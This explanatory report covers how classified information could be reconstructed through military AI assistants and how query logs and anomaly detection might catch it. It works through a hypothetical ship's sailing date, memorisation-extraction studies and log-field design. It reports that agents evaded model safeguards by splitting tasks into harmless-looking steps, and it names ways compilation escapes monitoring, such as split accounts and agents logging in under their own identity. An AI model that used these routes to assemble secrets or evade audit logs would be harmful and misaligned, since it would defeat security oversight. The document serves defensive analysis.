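# Query Logging and Anomaly Detection Against the Reconstruction of Classified Information Through Language Models

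## Classified information and the language models that handle it

Classified information is information that a government has formally ruled would damage national security if disclosed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now run on some of the networks where the US military keeps this information, and on unclassified military networks, where far more people can use them. On either kind of network, a person can reconstruct a secret they have no authority to see by asking a model many questions and piecing together answers that each look harmless.

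One defense is to keep a query log, a record of who asked a model what and when, what the model read to answer, and what it answered. Analysts or software can then search the log for people whose behavior is unusual, which is called anomaly detection. What this search can find depends on how agencies divide up their secrets and how a model gets access to them.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

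Executive Order 13526 governs classification in the United States. It ties the three main levels to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. Agencies must also protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which falls below these levels and includes some technical data under export controls.

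A clearance is a government's decision, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, even a person with the right clearance may see a secret only if their work requires it. Agencies formalize this rule with compartments, which restrict the material from one program or source to people on an access list. Even someone with a top-secret clearance cannot read the material unless they are on that list.

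Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, says in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) that an analyst who works on Iraq has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, however high that analyst's clearance. So the person who tries to reconstruct a secret may well be a cleared employee with a valid account and legitimate work on the system, whom a login check would not catch.

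### How a secret comes within a model's reach

The secret may have been in the model's training data. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well, and traces of particular documents can survive in those weights. Models memorize unevenly, and a passage that recurs many times in the training text is much more likely to be reproduced word for word than one that appeared once. German's warning that the right prompting could reveal the contents of any confidential file in a model's training data is therefore a little strong, but no one can easily certify that a given report has left no trace.

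When a user extracts classified information that a model learned in training, the log records only the question and the answer, because the model did not open a file. An auditor who reads the exchange later cannot tell which report the answer came from, or even whether the model had memorized the fact or guessed it. Researchers can only estimate which training documents influenced an answer. Doing so takes some computation, and ordinary logs do not include these estimates.

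Retrieval instead keeps documents in a separate library, which the system searches when a user asks a question. German gives the example of an analyst who asks for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a private library that indexes documents by meaning as well as by keyword. It then passes the relevant intelligence reports to a commercial model on secure servers, which writes an answer from them without having been trained on them. If the analyst asks about China, her question goes unanswered because the library she can access holds no classified documents on that country.

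This route can leave the fullest record of any. Besides the question and the answer, the log can list each document the system fetched, and an auditor can compare that list with the user's assignments. But someone has to decide to keep that log. German reports that secure systems often delete questions and answers from memory when a session ends, so that classified text neither remains there nor is used for later training. Monitoring then depends on a copy in a protected audit log, which a system can keep even if it wipes the assistant's working memory.

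In other cases, the system may contain no classified documents. Garrett Lee, who manages public-sector sales at the software company Broadcom, described such a case at a conference in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A military organization gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply-chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to face readiness problems over the next 60 days. The system combines the sources into an assessment of operational vulnerabilities that no single document contained. Lee's case is hypothetical, and Broadcom sells security products, but the scenario is plausible because a logistics officer would want to ask that kind of question.

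Compilation, also called aggregation or the mosaic effect, is combining items that are unclassified individually but reveal something classified together. Whether a particular combination counts as classified is a legal question with its own rule. Compilation leaves the least helpful record because the log shows ordinary questions about ordinary documents that the user had permission to read. If the model itself draws the conclusion, as in Lee's example, the conclusion appears in the answer. But if a more careful user asks about maintenance on Monday and deployments on Thursday, then combines the answers on paper, the classified fact never enters the log.

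### What runs where in late 2026

The US military's main portal for AI tools is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal is for unclassified work. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level", and these models have cleared Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorization for sensitive but unclassified data.

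More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are allowed to use the portal. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released on May 1, 2026, reported that over 1.3 million had done so, with tens of millions of prompts in five months. (The administration has rebranded the Defense Department as the Department of War, though changing the legal name takes an act of Congress.) Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users by the start of July. The total was a little over 1.7 million at the end of August. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes the August total as people actively using the platform, but RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*, which cites the Pentagon's release, gives it as unique users to date,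 so it includes everyone who logged in once and never came back.

The May figures also suggest roughly how many prompts a log would hold for a typical user. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million prompts, the average is about 15 to 70 per user over five months. Heavy users presumably account for a large part of that, so many people would have only a handful of logged prompts, which makes it hard to tell what is normal for them.

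Much less is public about classified networks. The May release announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 covers secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The announcements gave no availability dates for the models, and some of the companies were still settling terms. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count of users on these networks.

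Anthropic's Claude was in use there earlier, notably inside Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which Palantir operates. After a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and began to replace Claude. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved months before. He also describes Maven's users working with ChatGPT and Grok. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the matter who said that Claude was still embedded in Maven and in use until about the end of September. On October 5 the department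 said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A change of model can affect monitoring because people may phrase their questions differently to a new assistant, and a record of normal use built up on the old one may be a poor baseline for the new one.

As far as is publicly known, all of these models process classified documents without being trained on them, but that may change. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that a copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data center, that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and that company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. Officials planned to first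 test how well models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

The plan's current status is unclear, but commercial tools for this kind of training are now available. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes a platform, launched at the start of December, on which agencies can train and customize models on their own data. It can run in classified environments and on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside. The launch doesn't show that any agency has trained a model on secrets. If one does, the model's weights will contain information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, and the record of a question about them will not list the documents read.

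### Why a shared assistant strains compartments

Compartments developed around separate files, each with a label, an access list and someone responsible for it. Access is checked when a reader tries to open a file. A model trained on all the files at once has no equivalent check because its weights are not divided by compartment, so anyone allowed to question the model can question it about any of the files. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond told German. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told the same reporter that an assistant cannot do its job without taking in too much information.

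An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but that is expensive and loses the connections across files that made the assistant attractive. The companies in German's account sell retrieval instead. The secrets stay in separate document stores, the model processes what is retrieved from them, and the old check happens at retrieval. This design seems sounder. One of the vendors, Ask Sage, had subscriptions from 14,000 teams across 27 government agencies by April 2026.

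It still depends on the labels being right. In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained of incorrect classifications and ordered a pilot of AI tools to help manage them. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* adds that an earlier Air Force notice attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated programs. Too low a label is worse than overclassification, which mostly inconveniences people who should be able to read the document, because a retrieval system will return an underclassified document to anyone whose permissions match its label.

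Meanwhile the department is pushing its staff to pool data. "You are going to share your data, you're going to expose your data," said Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Mapes's office works across 800 data sources and reaches about 3 million users. At the same event, the Defense Logistics Agency described preparing its supply-chain data for AI so that it can predict shortages earlier. This data is similar to the data in Lee's hypothetical. Even if every permission check works, the department is deliberately removing the separation between files that made them slow and awkward to combine.

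### The rules on AI and classified information

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, sets government-wide standards for protecting classified information. In Notice 2026-01, its March 30 guidance on AI, ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI) into an AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment without the proper accreditation. It advises agencies to involve their information, security and classification officials before allowing such material on any AI system.

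The notice also sorts AI systems by what information they take in and release. An "open" system adapts to its users and surroundings, while a "closed" one stays fixed until its administrators change it. An "asymmetric" system draws in outside information but does not pass on what the user types. These distinctions help in assessing whether a secret could leak through a user's prompts. In reconstruction, however, the information passes from the system to the user, which can happen even on a fully accredited closed system.

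The notice does not address that danger. It contains nothing about compilation through queries, or about whether agencies must log prompts, how long they must keep the logs, or who should read them. ISOO does restate that Executive Order 13526 and its regulations apply in full to AI systems, and separate rules already require monitoring on government networks. But an agency could comply fully with the notice while using an assistant that keeps no record of its users' questions.

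### Four measures of a monitor

Any method of flagging people from a query log will miss some real attempts and flag some innocent users, and four measures describe how often these errors occur.

The detection rate is the share of real attempts that the monitor flags. Measuring it requires a set of known attempts, which in practice come from staged exercises or old cases. Attempts that nobody noticed cannot be counted, so a published detection rate covers only the kinds of attempt that the testers thought of or happened to catch.

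The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent users, queries or weeks that the monitor flags. The unit matters a great deal. A monitor with a rate that seems negligible per query can still flag a substantial part of an innocent workforce over a year, because each person asks so many questions.

The base rate is how common real attempts are in the monitored population, so improving the detection software does not change it. There is no public figure for the base rate of reconstruction attempts through language models on classified networks.

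Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attempts, is the measure that matters most to an investigator who opens a case file. People often confuse it with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent people who are flagged. Precision also depends on the base rate, so where real attempts are very rare, even a good monitor with a low false-alarm rate will mostly flag innocent people.

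## What counts as reconstructing classified content

Reconstruction means obtaining classified content through a model's answers without being authorized to have that content. The person may be authorized to use the model and read each answer, but not to have the information that the answers reveal together or the document that an answer turns out to repeat.

The simplest way to reconstruct classified content is to recover text that the model memorized in training, sometimes in a single answer. Combining authorized answers usually takes longer, because no single answer contains the secret. A user can also infer a secret from public facts, such as ship spotters' photographs, budget tables and journal articles, with the model supplying general knowledge and some of the reasoning. Real cases would probably mix these methods. For example, a collector could combine a public tide table with an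 internal delivery schedule, and a sentence the model partly memorized might supply the missing detail.

### Spills, loose permissions and copied models

Other security problems can look similar to reconstruction in a log. In a spill, classified information ends up on a system that isn't approved for it, for example because an officer pastes a secret paragraph into an unclassified chatbot. The officer usually had the right to read the paragraph, and security staff have to find and delete the copies.

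Loose permissions are a different problem from reconstruction. Suppose a user asks about fuel prices, and the search returns a classified file that someone stored in the wrong folder. Taken literally, the definition of reconstruction covers this case too, since the user has received a secret in an answer. It is better to treat the two separately, because correcting the failed control solves this problem, whereas someone can compile a secret even when every permission is correct. The misplaced file will also appear by name in any log that lists the documents fetched.

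Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities collects a very large number of its answers, often through many accounts, and trains another model on them. They don't care about any particular fact. But the traffic is heavy and systematic, so anomaly detection might well flag it, and an investigator would then have to work out what the person was after.

### A sailing date in four questions

In a hypothetical case, a navy ship will sail on one of the 30 days of a month, and the date is classified Secret. An outsider has no reason to think any day is more likely than another. Four facts about the port are unclassified, and the base's AI assistant will give them to anyone with an account.

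| Subject of the question | What the answer shows | Days left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the channel | The loaded ship can leave only at the highest tides, on the 3rd to 7th and the 18th to 22nd | 10 | 1.58 |
| Food deliveries | The ship's last delivery arrives late on the 18th | 4 | 1.32 |
| Harbor tugs | The tugs are away on the 19th and 20th | 2 | 1 |
| Pier bookings | Another ship takes the pier early on the 22nd | 1 | 1 |

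One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so an answer that narrows *N* possible days to *M* gives log₂(*N*/*M*) bits. Narrowing 30 days to 10 gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The four answers together narrow the 30 days to one, the 21st, which gives log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits (the rounded figures in the table add up to slightly less).

The order of the questions changes how much each answer reveals, but not the total. Someone who asks about the pier first rules out only the last nine days of the month, which is worth 0.51 bits, while someone who asks about it last gains a full bit and learns the date. A fixed score for how revealing the pier schedule is would therefore be wrong for many of the people who ask about it.

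The secret also leaks before the answers narrow it to one date. After three answers, two possible days remain, and a person who wants to photograph the ship can go on both. The official who classified the date would have to decide whether "the 21st or the 22nd" is also Secret. A monitor that waits for the fourth question may miss an adversary who stops after three.

### Intent, authorization or result

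Suppose three people ask these four questions in the same words. One is a planner who needs the date to arrange the ship's escort. Another is a curious reader, a clerk on the base who likes ships. The third is a collector gathering sailing dates for a foreign intelligence service.

The definition combines result with authorization, so the curious reader and the collector have reconstructed the date, but the planner, who was authorized to know it, has not. This seems right. If only the result mattered, the planner would also have reconstructed the date, even though she was doing her job. If only intent mattered, the collector alone would have done so. That fits ordinary ideas of blame, but it leaves out the reader, who now knows a secret he has no authority to know and may repeat it.

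The planner is exempt only if she has a need-to-know, which ISOO's text of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines as a determination within the executive branch that a person requires specific classified information for a lawful governmental function. Her own belief that she needs the date is not such a determination. Without one, she is reconstructing classified content too, though a supervisor would probably resolve this with a form.

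Intent matters afterwards, when someone decides how to respond to the reader. Under the order, a person commits a violation by deliberately or negligently doing something that would foreseeably expose classified information to someone unauthorized. Idle questions about tides and tugs don't seem to meet that standard.

The reader could receive the four answers over a month and never connect them. But the order defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so he arguably had access once the fourth answer arrived. An auditor can tell from the log that the answers he received were enough to draw the conclusion, but not whether he drew it.

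Because the four questions are identical, a monitor cannot use them to tell the reader from the collector, and it can tell the planner from either only with records of who is assigned to what. If it flags the reader, it has detected a reconstruction but not a spy. An evaluator who counts the reader as a real attempt will report higher precision for the same monitor than one who counts him as a false alarm. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher explains whether it counts people like him as successes.

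### When a combination becomes classified

The sailing date is an easy case in one respect, because an official had already classified it. Other combinations reveal something that no official has yet considered. Section 1.7(e) of the order allows the government to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and is not otherwise revealed by the individual items.

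The second condition is a matter of fact. The combination of the four port facts meets it because none of them gives the date on its own. The combination would fail if the pier booking named the day the navy ship was leaving, since that item alone would reveal the secret.

The standards for classification are harder to meet. The decision must come from an original classification authority, an official authorized in writing to classify information for the first time. The US government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans and operations, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Even then, the order provides only that the compilation "may be classified", so a compilation of unclassified facts doesn't become classified automatically.

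ISOO's training booklet *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010, revised 2018) gives examples of unclassified facts that become classified when combined. In one, a page lists the weight, height, length and cost of "widget A", each unclassified on its own. The weight and height together are Secret, while every other combination remains unclassified, and the page must carry a note explaining this. Another example comes from a classification guide, in which an original classification authority lists what is classified about a subject. Under that guide, one report of a theater-wide outage is unclassified, but two or more in the same document are Secret.

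"The same document" is clear enough when the documents are paper. The order's definition of a document includes any recorded information, whatever the medium, so a chat transcript presumably counts as one. It is less clear whether two chats a week apart count as the same document, and the booklet's examples don't cover that case.

ISOO clarified the rule in April 2017 in Notice 2017-02. According to the booklet, the notice extended compilation to items already classified at a lower level. For example, a mission and its location might each be Confidential but become Secret when they appear together. According to *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, ISOO's index of its notices, Notice 2017-02 also explains when a compilation of unclassified information requires an original classification decision and who must make it.

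That requirement looks like a bottleneck. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the last government-wide counts, for 2017. Officials made 58,501 original decisions that year, compared with 49 million derivative ones, in which staff carry an existing decision over into a new document. Harper says the agencies' data was notoriously poor, so the figures are rough. Still, an assistant that answers tens of millions of prompts could produce new combinations far faster than officials can rule on them.

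Under section 1.3(e), someone without classification authority who originates information they believe needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But when a model infers such information in reply to a routine question, the user may not realize that the answer is new or sensitive.

The distinction affects what a security office can monitor. The office can put the sailing date on a list of protected facts and watch for questions that narrow it down, but it can't list something like the readiness forecast in Garrett Lee's hypothetical until somebody has thought of it.

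Both the order and the clarification still appear to be in force. ISOO's March 2026 notice on AI treats the order as governing. In September, the Knight First Amendment Institute described the classification system as running almost entirely on executive orders and linked to this one. ISOO's list of notices, which has entries up to November 4, 2026, still includes Notice 2017-02 and doesn't list it as canceled.

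British policy is somewhat different. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.5*, updated in August 2024, recognizes aggregation by volume as well as by links between items. Under the guidance, combining data will not usually change the classification of the components, though a new piece of data formed by association may need a higher one. The dataset as a whole should not usually need a higher classification than its parts, so that staff can keep sharing those parts. The guidance suggests extra markings or stronger technical controls instead.

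The American rule is narrower, since only a new association or relationship counts, and more formal, since a particular kind of official has to approve. The British guidance leaves more to each organization's judgment. That flexibility is useful for an AI assistant, because an organization can put tighter controls on a combined library without deciding that anything in it is secret.

### Two weapons designs worked out without access

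The main exception to the executive order is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers. The Act defines a category called Restricted Data by its subject, which includes the design of nuclear weapons, regardless of who produced it. The government has long taken this to mean that such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The Act covers two well-known cases in which people without access to classified material worked out weapons information.

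In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear bomb. It recruited physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design one without access to classified material. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, which is harder to design than the simplest uranium type. To test a component, they described the test on paper, an intermediary took the request into the classified side of the laboratory, and results came back. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible.

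Those test results make the experiment more like querying a language model, because the physicists questioned a knowledgeable source they couldn't inspect and built on the replies. They arrived at content they had no access to, but their employer had asked them to try. If permission to make the attempt counted as authorization, their work would not count as reconstruction, and the experiment would have had no point. So authorization has to mean permission to access the content itself. By the same definition, when staff stage attempts to test a monitor, their questions should trigger it, even though nobody will discipline them.

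Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb by reading the open literature, touring weapons plants and interviewing people who knew the field. He wrote an article about it for a magazine, *The Progressive*. In March 1979 the government sued to stop publication, and Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster by helping it avoid approaches that don't work, though he doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information. The government then dropped its suit, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may suppress a secret that someone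 has assembled from open sources.

Morland wanted to provoke a debate about secrecy and had no interest in building a bomb. But he arrived at content that the government held secret and he had no authority to have, so he reconstructed classified content under the test of result and authorization.

The legal position would be different for a ship's sailing date. The executive order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. If a civilian at home worked out the date from public facts, his notes would probably not be classified, even though they would contain the same date as the ship's orders. If the curious reader made the same inference at work, on a government network, the resulting notes probably could be classified.

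### Whether a derivable fact is still a secret

One argument for publishing Morland's article also applies to query monitoring. The argument is that a fact people can derive from public sources is no longer a secret, and treating it as one mostly harms people who ask honest questions, because a capable foreign service will have derived it already. Parts of the official guidance lend it some support. Under the order, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and ISOO's booklet warns against hindering access to unclassified information by classifying it unnecessarily.

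However, under the order, information isn't automatically declassified when the same information is disclosed elsewhere without authorization. Deriving a fact also takes work. The Livermore physicists needed about three person-years, and Warren was concerned about the time that an article could save. Secrecy of this kind delays an adversary, which can be enough for the navy if the ship sails on the 21st and the adversary works out the date on the 25th.

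Language models make it faster to piece together classified information from unclassified data. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo discussed this in February 2024, when he led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's study group on generative AI. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models*, he says that unclassified data could already add up to classified information before generative AI. He sees the difference in "the speed and the way that LLMs can do it" and in the amount of information they can reach. His example is someone who combines several small details about operations to learn where a unit will be and when. Lugo also doubted whether anyone could trust a model's output to be real, let alone classified. His doubt is reasonable, because a date from a model may be a secret or a guess stated with confidence.

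The objection is strong against monitoring for inferences from public facts but much weaker against monitoring for compilations of internal ones. If all the pieces are public, a collector can use a commercial model at home, and the government's log will not record it. Flagging government staff who ask the same questions would then achieve little. In the ship example, however, the delivery date, the tug roster and the pier booking are internal, so the collector needs the base's assistant, or someone with an account, to get them.

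### What recent models give up, and what they can piece together

Public measurements of how easily models reproduce stored text come from outside classified systems. Researchers showed in 2021 that they could recover training passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, measured the risk document by document, using Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. For each of 500 training documents containing a real email address or phone number, he gave the model the text just before the address or number, generated 32 continuations, and checked whether any of them reproduced it exactly.

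A model might produce a very common address in any context, so Maricato counted a document as leaked only if the model produced its address or number after the correct opening but not after an unrelated one. The largest model he tested, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), leaked 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%. The smallest, with 410 million, leaked 5.6%. Leakage was about three times as common after computer code and similar text as after ordinary prose, where the largest model's rate was 12.1%. Intelligence reports are mostly prose, so 12.1% is probably a better guide for them than 16.6%.

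Pythia is small and old by current standards and was never trained to refuse requests, as commercial assistants are. Its rates can't be assumed to hold for a military model, though their rise with model size is concerning. The attacker also needs the text that precedes the secret, but Maricato found that 16 tokens (roughly a dozen words) were enough. Someone who had seen the opening of a classified paragraph might have that much. On a monitored assistant, however, the attack could leave the same odd fragment in the log 32 times, which would be very easy to notice.

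Maricato's results also cast doubt on a common check, the membership test, which uses a model's behavior to infer which documents were in its training data. Researchers usually report the test's average accuracy. In his experiments, the model's sampled text added no significant information beyond what a simple word-based classifier got from the documents alone. An agency that relied on average accuracy could conclude that its model was safe while particular documents remained easy to extract.

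Removing the secret from the training data may not be enough either, if hints to it remain. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although none of that training text named it.

Newer work deals with agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as search. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) uses the term "aggregation inference" for the problem of deciding whether a person may see a result that combines sources they are allowed to see separately. Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI, which has an interest in the subject, but the problem is real, since two agents may retrieve data from different sources and a third may write up the combination.

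Tallam cites a 2026 study by Li in which agents with web search linked anonymized interviews to specific people. The agents got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless. Tallam also cites an attack that breaks a request into harmless-looking subtasks, which succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Only one of the attack's four techniques was combining identifying details, so 71% is not a success rate for compilation. Both results come from civilian settings, but the mechanism would also apply to the ship. A person could ask when the ship is likely to leave, and the agents would look up the tides, the food delivery, the tugs and the pier on their own.

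A single request that leads to four lookups is in some ways easier to audit than four separate questions, because one record can hold the request, the lookups and the conclusion. But it also removes most of the effort that used to separate the curious reader from the collector, since the reader no longer has to think of looking up the tugs.

### Guidance from the Pentagon and the Army

Lugo told DefenseScoop that Task Force Lima was writing a classification guide for language models and that he could not call the mission complete without it. The task force was also supporting an interagency team with a similar project for the whole government. It was part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) is public. The guide does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon finished it or how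 it treats a series of questions from one person.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) on January 28, 2025, as memorandum PPM CIO-059. *Army CIO Seeks Implementation of Framework to Safeguard Data* (Petersen, 2025) describes the framework as a process for identifying, assessing and reducing risks as the Army manages data and develops products from it. The framework applies whenever an office joins data products, builds a new system or does other work that may raise aggregation concerns.

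The process has six steps. First, the office combining the data lists what it is combining and identifies the risks. At this stage it must also tell the relevant original classification authority if a new or updated classification guide may be needed. Second, it ranks the risks and checks whether the intended use of the data is authorized. Third, it determines how sensitive the combination is. Fourth, it re-examines the plan and draws up a data protection agreement. Fifth, it puts the protections in place, and sixth, it monitors and reassesses them every year. According to a footnote, aggregation may amount to compilation under the executive order if an original classification authority determines that it does.

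This is a sensible way to catch foreseeable combinations before an assistant goes into service. An Army office that loaded tug rosters and pier bookings into one library would have a duty to ask what they reveal together. But the framework gives the owner of a system with a current authorization to operate a lighter way to comply, which is to certify once a year that the system has suitable controls and that its risk review considered each step's objectives. The framework also calls for continuous monitoring of whether the protections on the data still work, but it does not require anyone to track which answers a particular user has already received.

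## What a query log records and whom it identifies

To know which answers a user has already received, an agency must keep those answers and link them to the right person. A query log can do both, but one agency might log only who logged in and when, while another might log every prompt and every document the model read.

### What each field is for

A log needs about nine fields if auditors are to have a chance of recognizing every form of reconstruction.

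| Field | What it holds | What auditors miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The named individual behind the account | Compilation over several sessions, because the questions no longer belong to anyone |
| Clearance | The user's level and access lists on that day | Memorized text that reaches someone outside its compartment |
| Task | The assignment the user was working on | Compilation by a cleared employee with no need to know |
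| Time | When the user asked and the model answered | Slow compilation, and whether the pieces were still current |
| Prompt | The exact text, with anything pasted in | Extraction that starts from a document's opening words, and inference from public facts the user supplies |
| Documents retrieved | The files and passages fetched, with their versions | Compilation from internal files that the answers only paraphrase |
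| Answer | The exact text | Memorized secrets, and conclusions the model drew itself |
| Refusal | That the system declined, and under which rule | Inference from the pattern of refusals |
| Agent | The program that acted, and the person it acted for | Compilation that a program carried out in steps |

The log has to record the clearance the user held on the day of the query, because people change jobs and an auditor who looks it up six months later may get the wrong one. The user's task is harder to record accurately. An assistant could ask users to pick a project from a list, but a dishonest user will pick a plausible one. The false entry still gives an investigator a specific statement to check.

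The system also has to store the answer. Models usually generate text partly at random, so an auditor who repeats the prompt may get a different reply. If the agency has since replaced the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, the auditor may not be able to run the prompt on it again.

A refusal can reveal a secret if an assistant declines only the questions that touch on it, but refusals are easy to leave out of a log because nothing seems to have happened. For example, a user asks whether a ship will sail on the 19th, then the 20th, and the assistant says no each time. When he asks about the 21st, the assistant declines to discuss ship movements. He now has the date, but a log of completed answers contains only the two harmless denials and omits the refusal that revealed it.

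### The ship's four questions as log entries

Suppose the clerk who likes ships puts his four questions to the base's assistant during the month before the ship sails. The log might look like this:

| Day and time | Prompt | Documents retrieved | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd, 12:10 | When can a loaded ship that size use the channel next month? | Tide table, channel survey | 3rd to 7th and 18th to 22nd |
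| 11th, 12:25 | When is the ship's last food delivery? | Supply schedule | Late on the 18th |
| 19th, 12:05 | When are the harbor tugs away? | Tug roster | 19th and 20th |
| 27th, 12:40 | When does the next ship take that pier? | Pier bookings | Early on the 22nd |

The remaining fields are the same in every row. They give the clerk's name and show that he lacks access to sailing plans and stated no task. They record no refusals and no agent. The sailing date appears nowhere in the log, so an auditor has to work out from the answers that the 21st is the only date left.

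If the log omitted the names, these would be four routine questions, about eight days apart, among all the others people at the base asked that month. An auditor who has the log but not the answers knows which files the assistant opened, but not what the clerk learned from them. The pier sheet, for example, might list 40 bookings, and the auditor couldn't tell which of them the assistant gave the clerk.

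If the clerk instead asks an agent when the ship is likely to leave, the agent gives the 21st. The log of an unclassified system now contains a Secret date, which is a spill, and security staff have to remove the date from both the log and its backups.

### Whose queries they are

All of this assumes linkage, which means knowing which queries come from the same person or group. Linkage is much easier on classified networks because every account belongs to a named person whom the government has investigated. The U.S. government's *Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), filed against Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents online, includes the user agreement he signed in July 2021. The agreement forbids users to share a password, log on for someone else, mask their identity or leave a live terminal unattended. A log on such a network starts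 with a real name, but it can record one person's queries under the name of a colleague who left a terminal unlocked.

One person may also legitimately hold several accounts, for example on GenAI.mil, a Secret network and a Top Secret network. If each network keeps its own log, nobody sees all the questions together. Suppose the clerk asks about tides and food from one account, and about tugs and the pier from another. The first account's answers leave four possible days (2.91 bits of information), and the second's leave 19 (0.66 bits). A monitor that analyzes each account separately would still count at least four possible days, although the clerk knows the date from the combined answers.

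Two colleagues who split the questions between them produce the same pattern, even if the system identifies both correctly. Auditors then have to infer the connection from their questions, which is a separate and harder problem.

On a public service, an account may require little more than an email address, and one person can open several. The government's own logs already identified Teixeira by name, but he posted the documents on Discord, a chat platform, under a username. PBS's *Billing records from Discord server helped FBI identify suspect* (2023) describes how payment records and interviews with other members helped the FBI find him.

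A public service also divides the record between two owners, since an agency can record what its staff upload but the provider holds the complete conversation. In 2025 a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had special permission to try the public version of ChatGPT and uploaded contracting documents to it. According to ClearanceJobs, which cites reporting by Politico, existing security controls flagged the material and the agency began an internal review. The documents were sensitive but unclassified, so this was not strictly a spill, though it happened in the same way. Such controls inspect outgoing material, so they would do little about the clerk, whose questions about tides and tugs contain nothing sensitive.

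### When an agent asks

Agents make it harder to link queries to a person, even inside the government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) reports that the Pentagon has authorized agents built by its personnel on GenAI.mil to work with its most sensitive unclassified data. If such an agent logs in under its own account, the document server records a program reading many files but not the person it is reading them for. If ten people share the agent, its account mixes their questions, and a collector's questions can pass for ordinary office work.

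A log can trace an agent's lookup to the person behind it if every lookup carries the agent's identity, the person's identity, and a number that ties it to the original request. When one agent passes part of a job to another, it has to pass that number too. This is ordinary engineering, but every tool in the chain has to support it, and a single older database that accepts only one username breaks the link.

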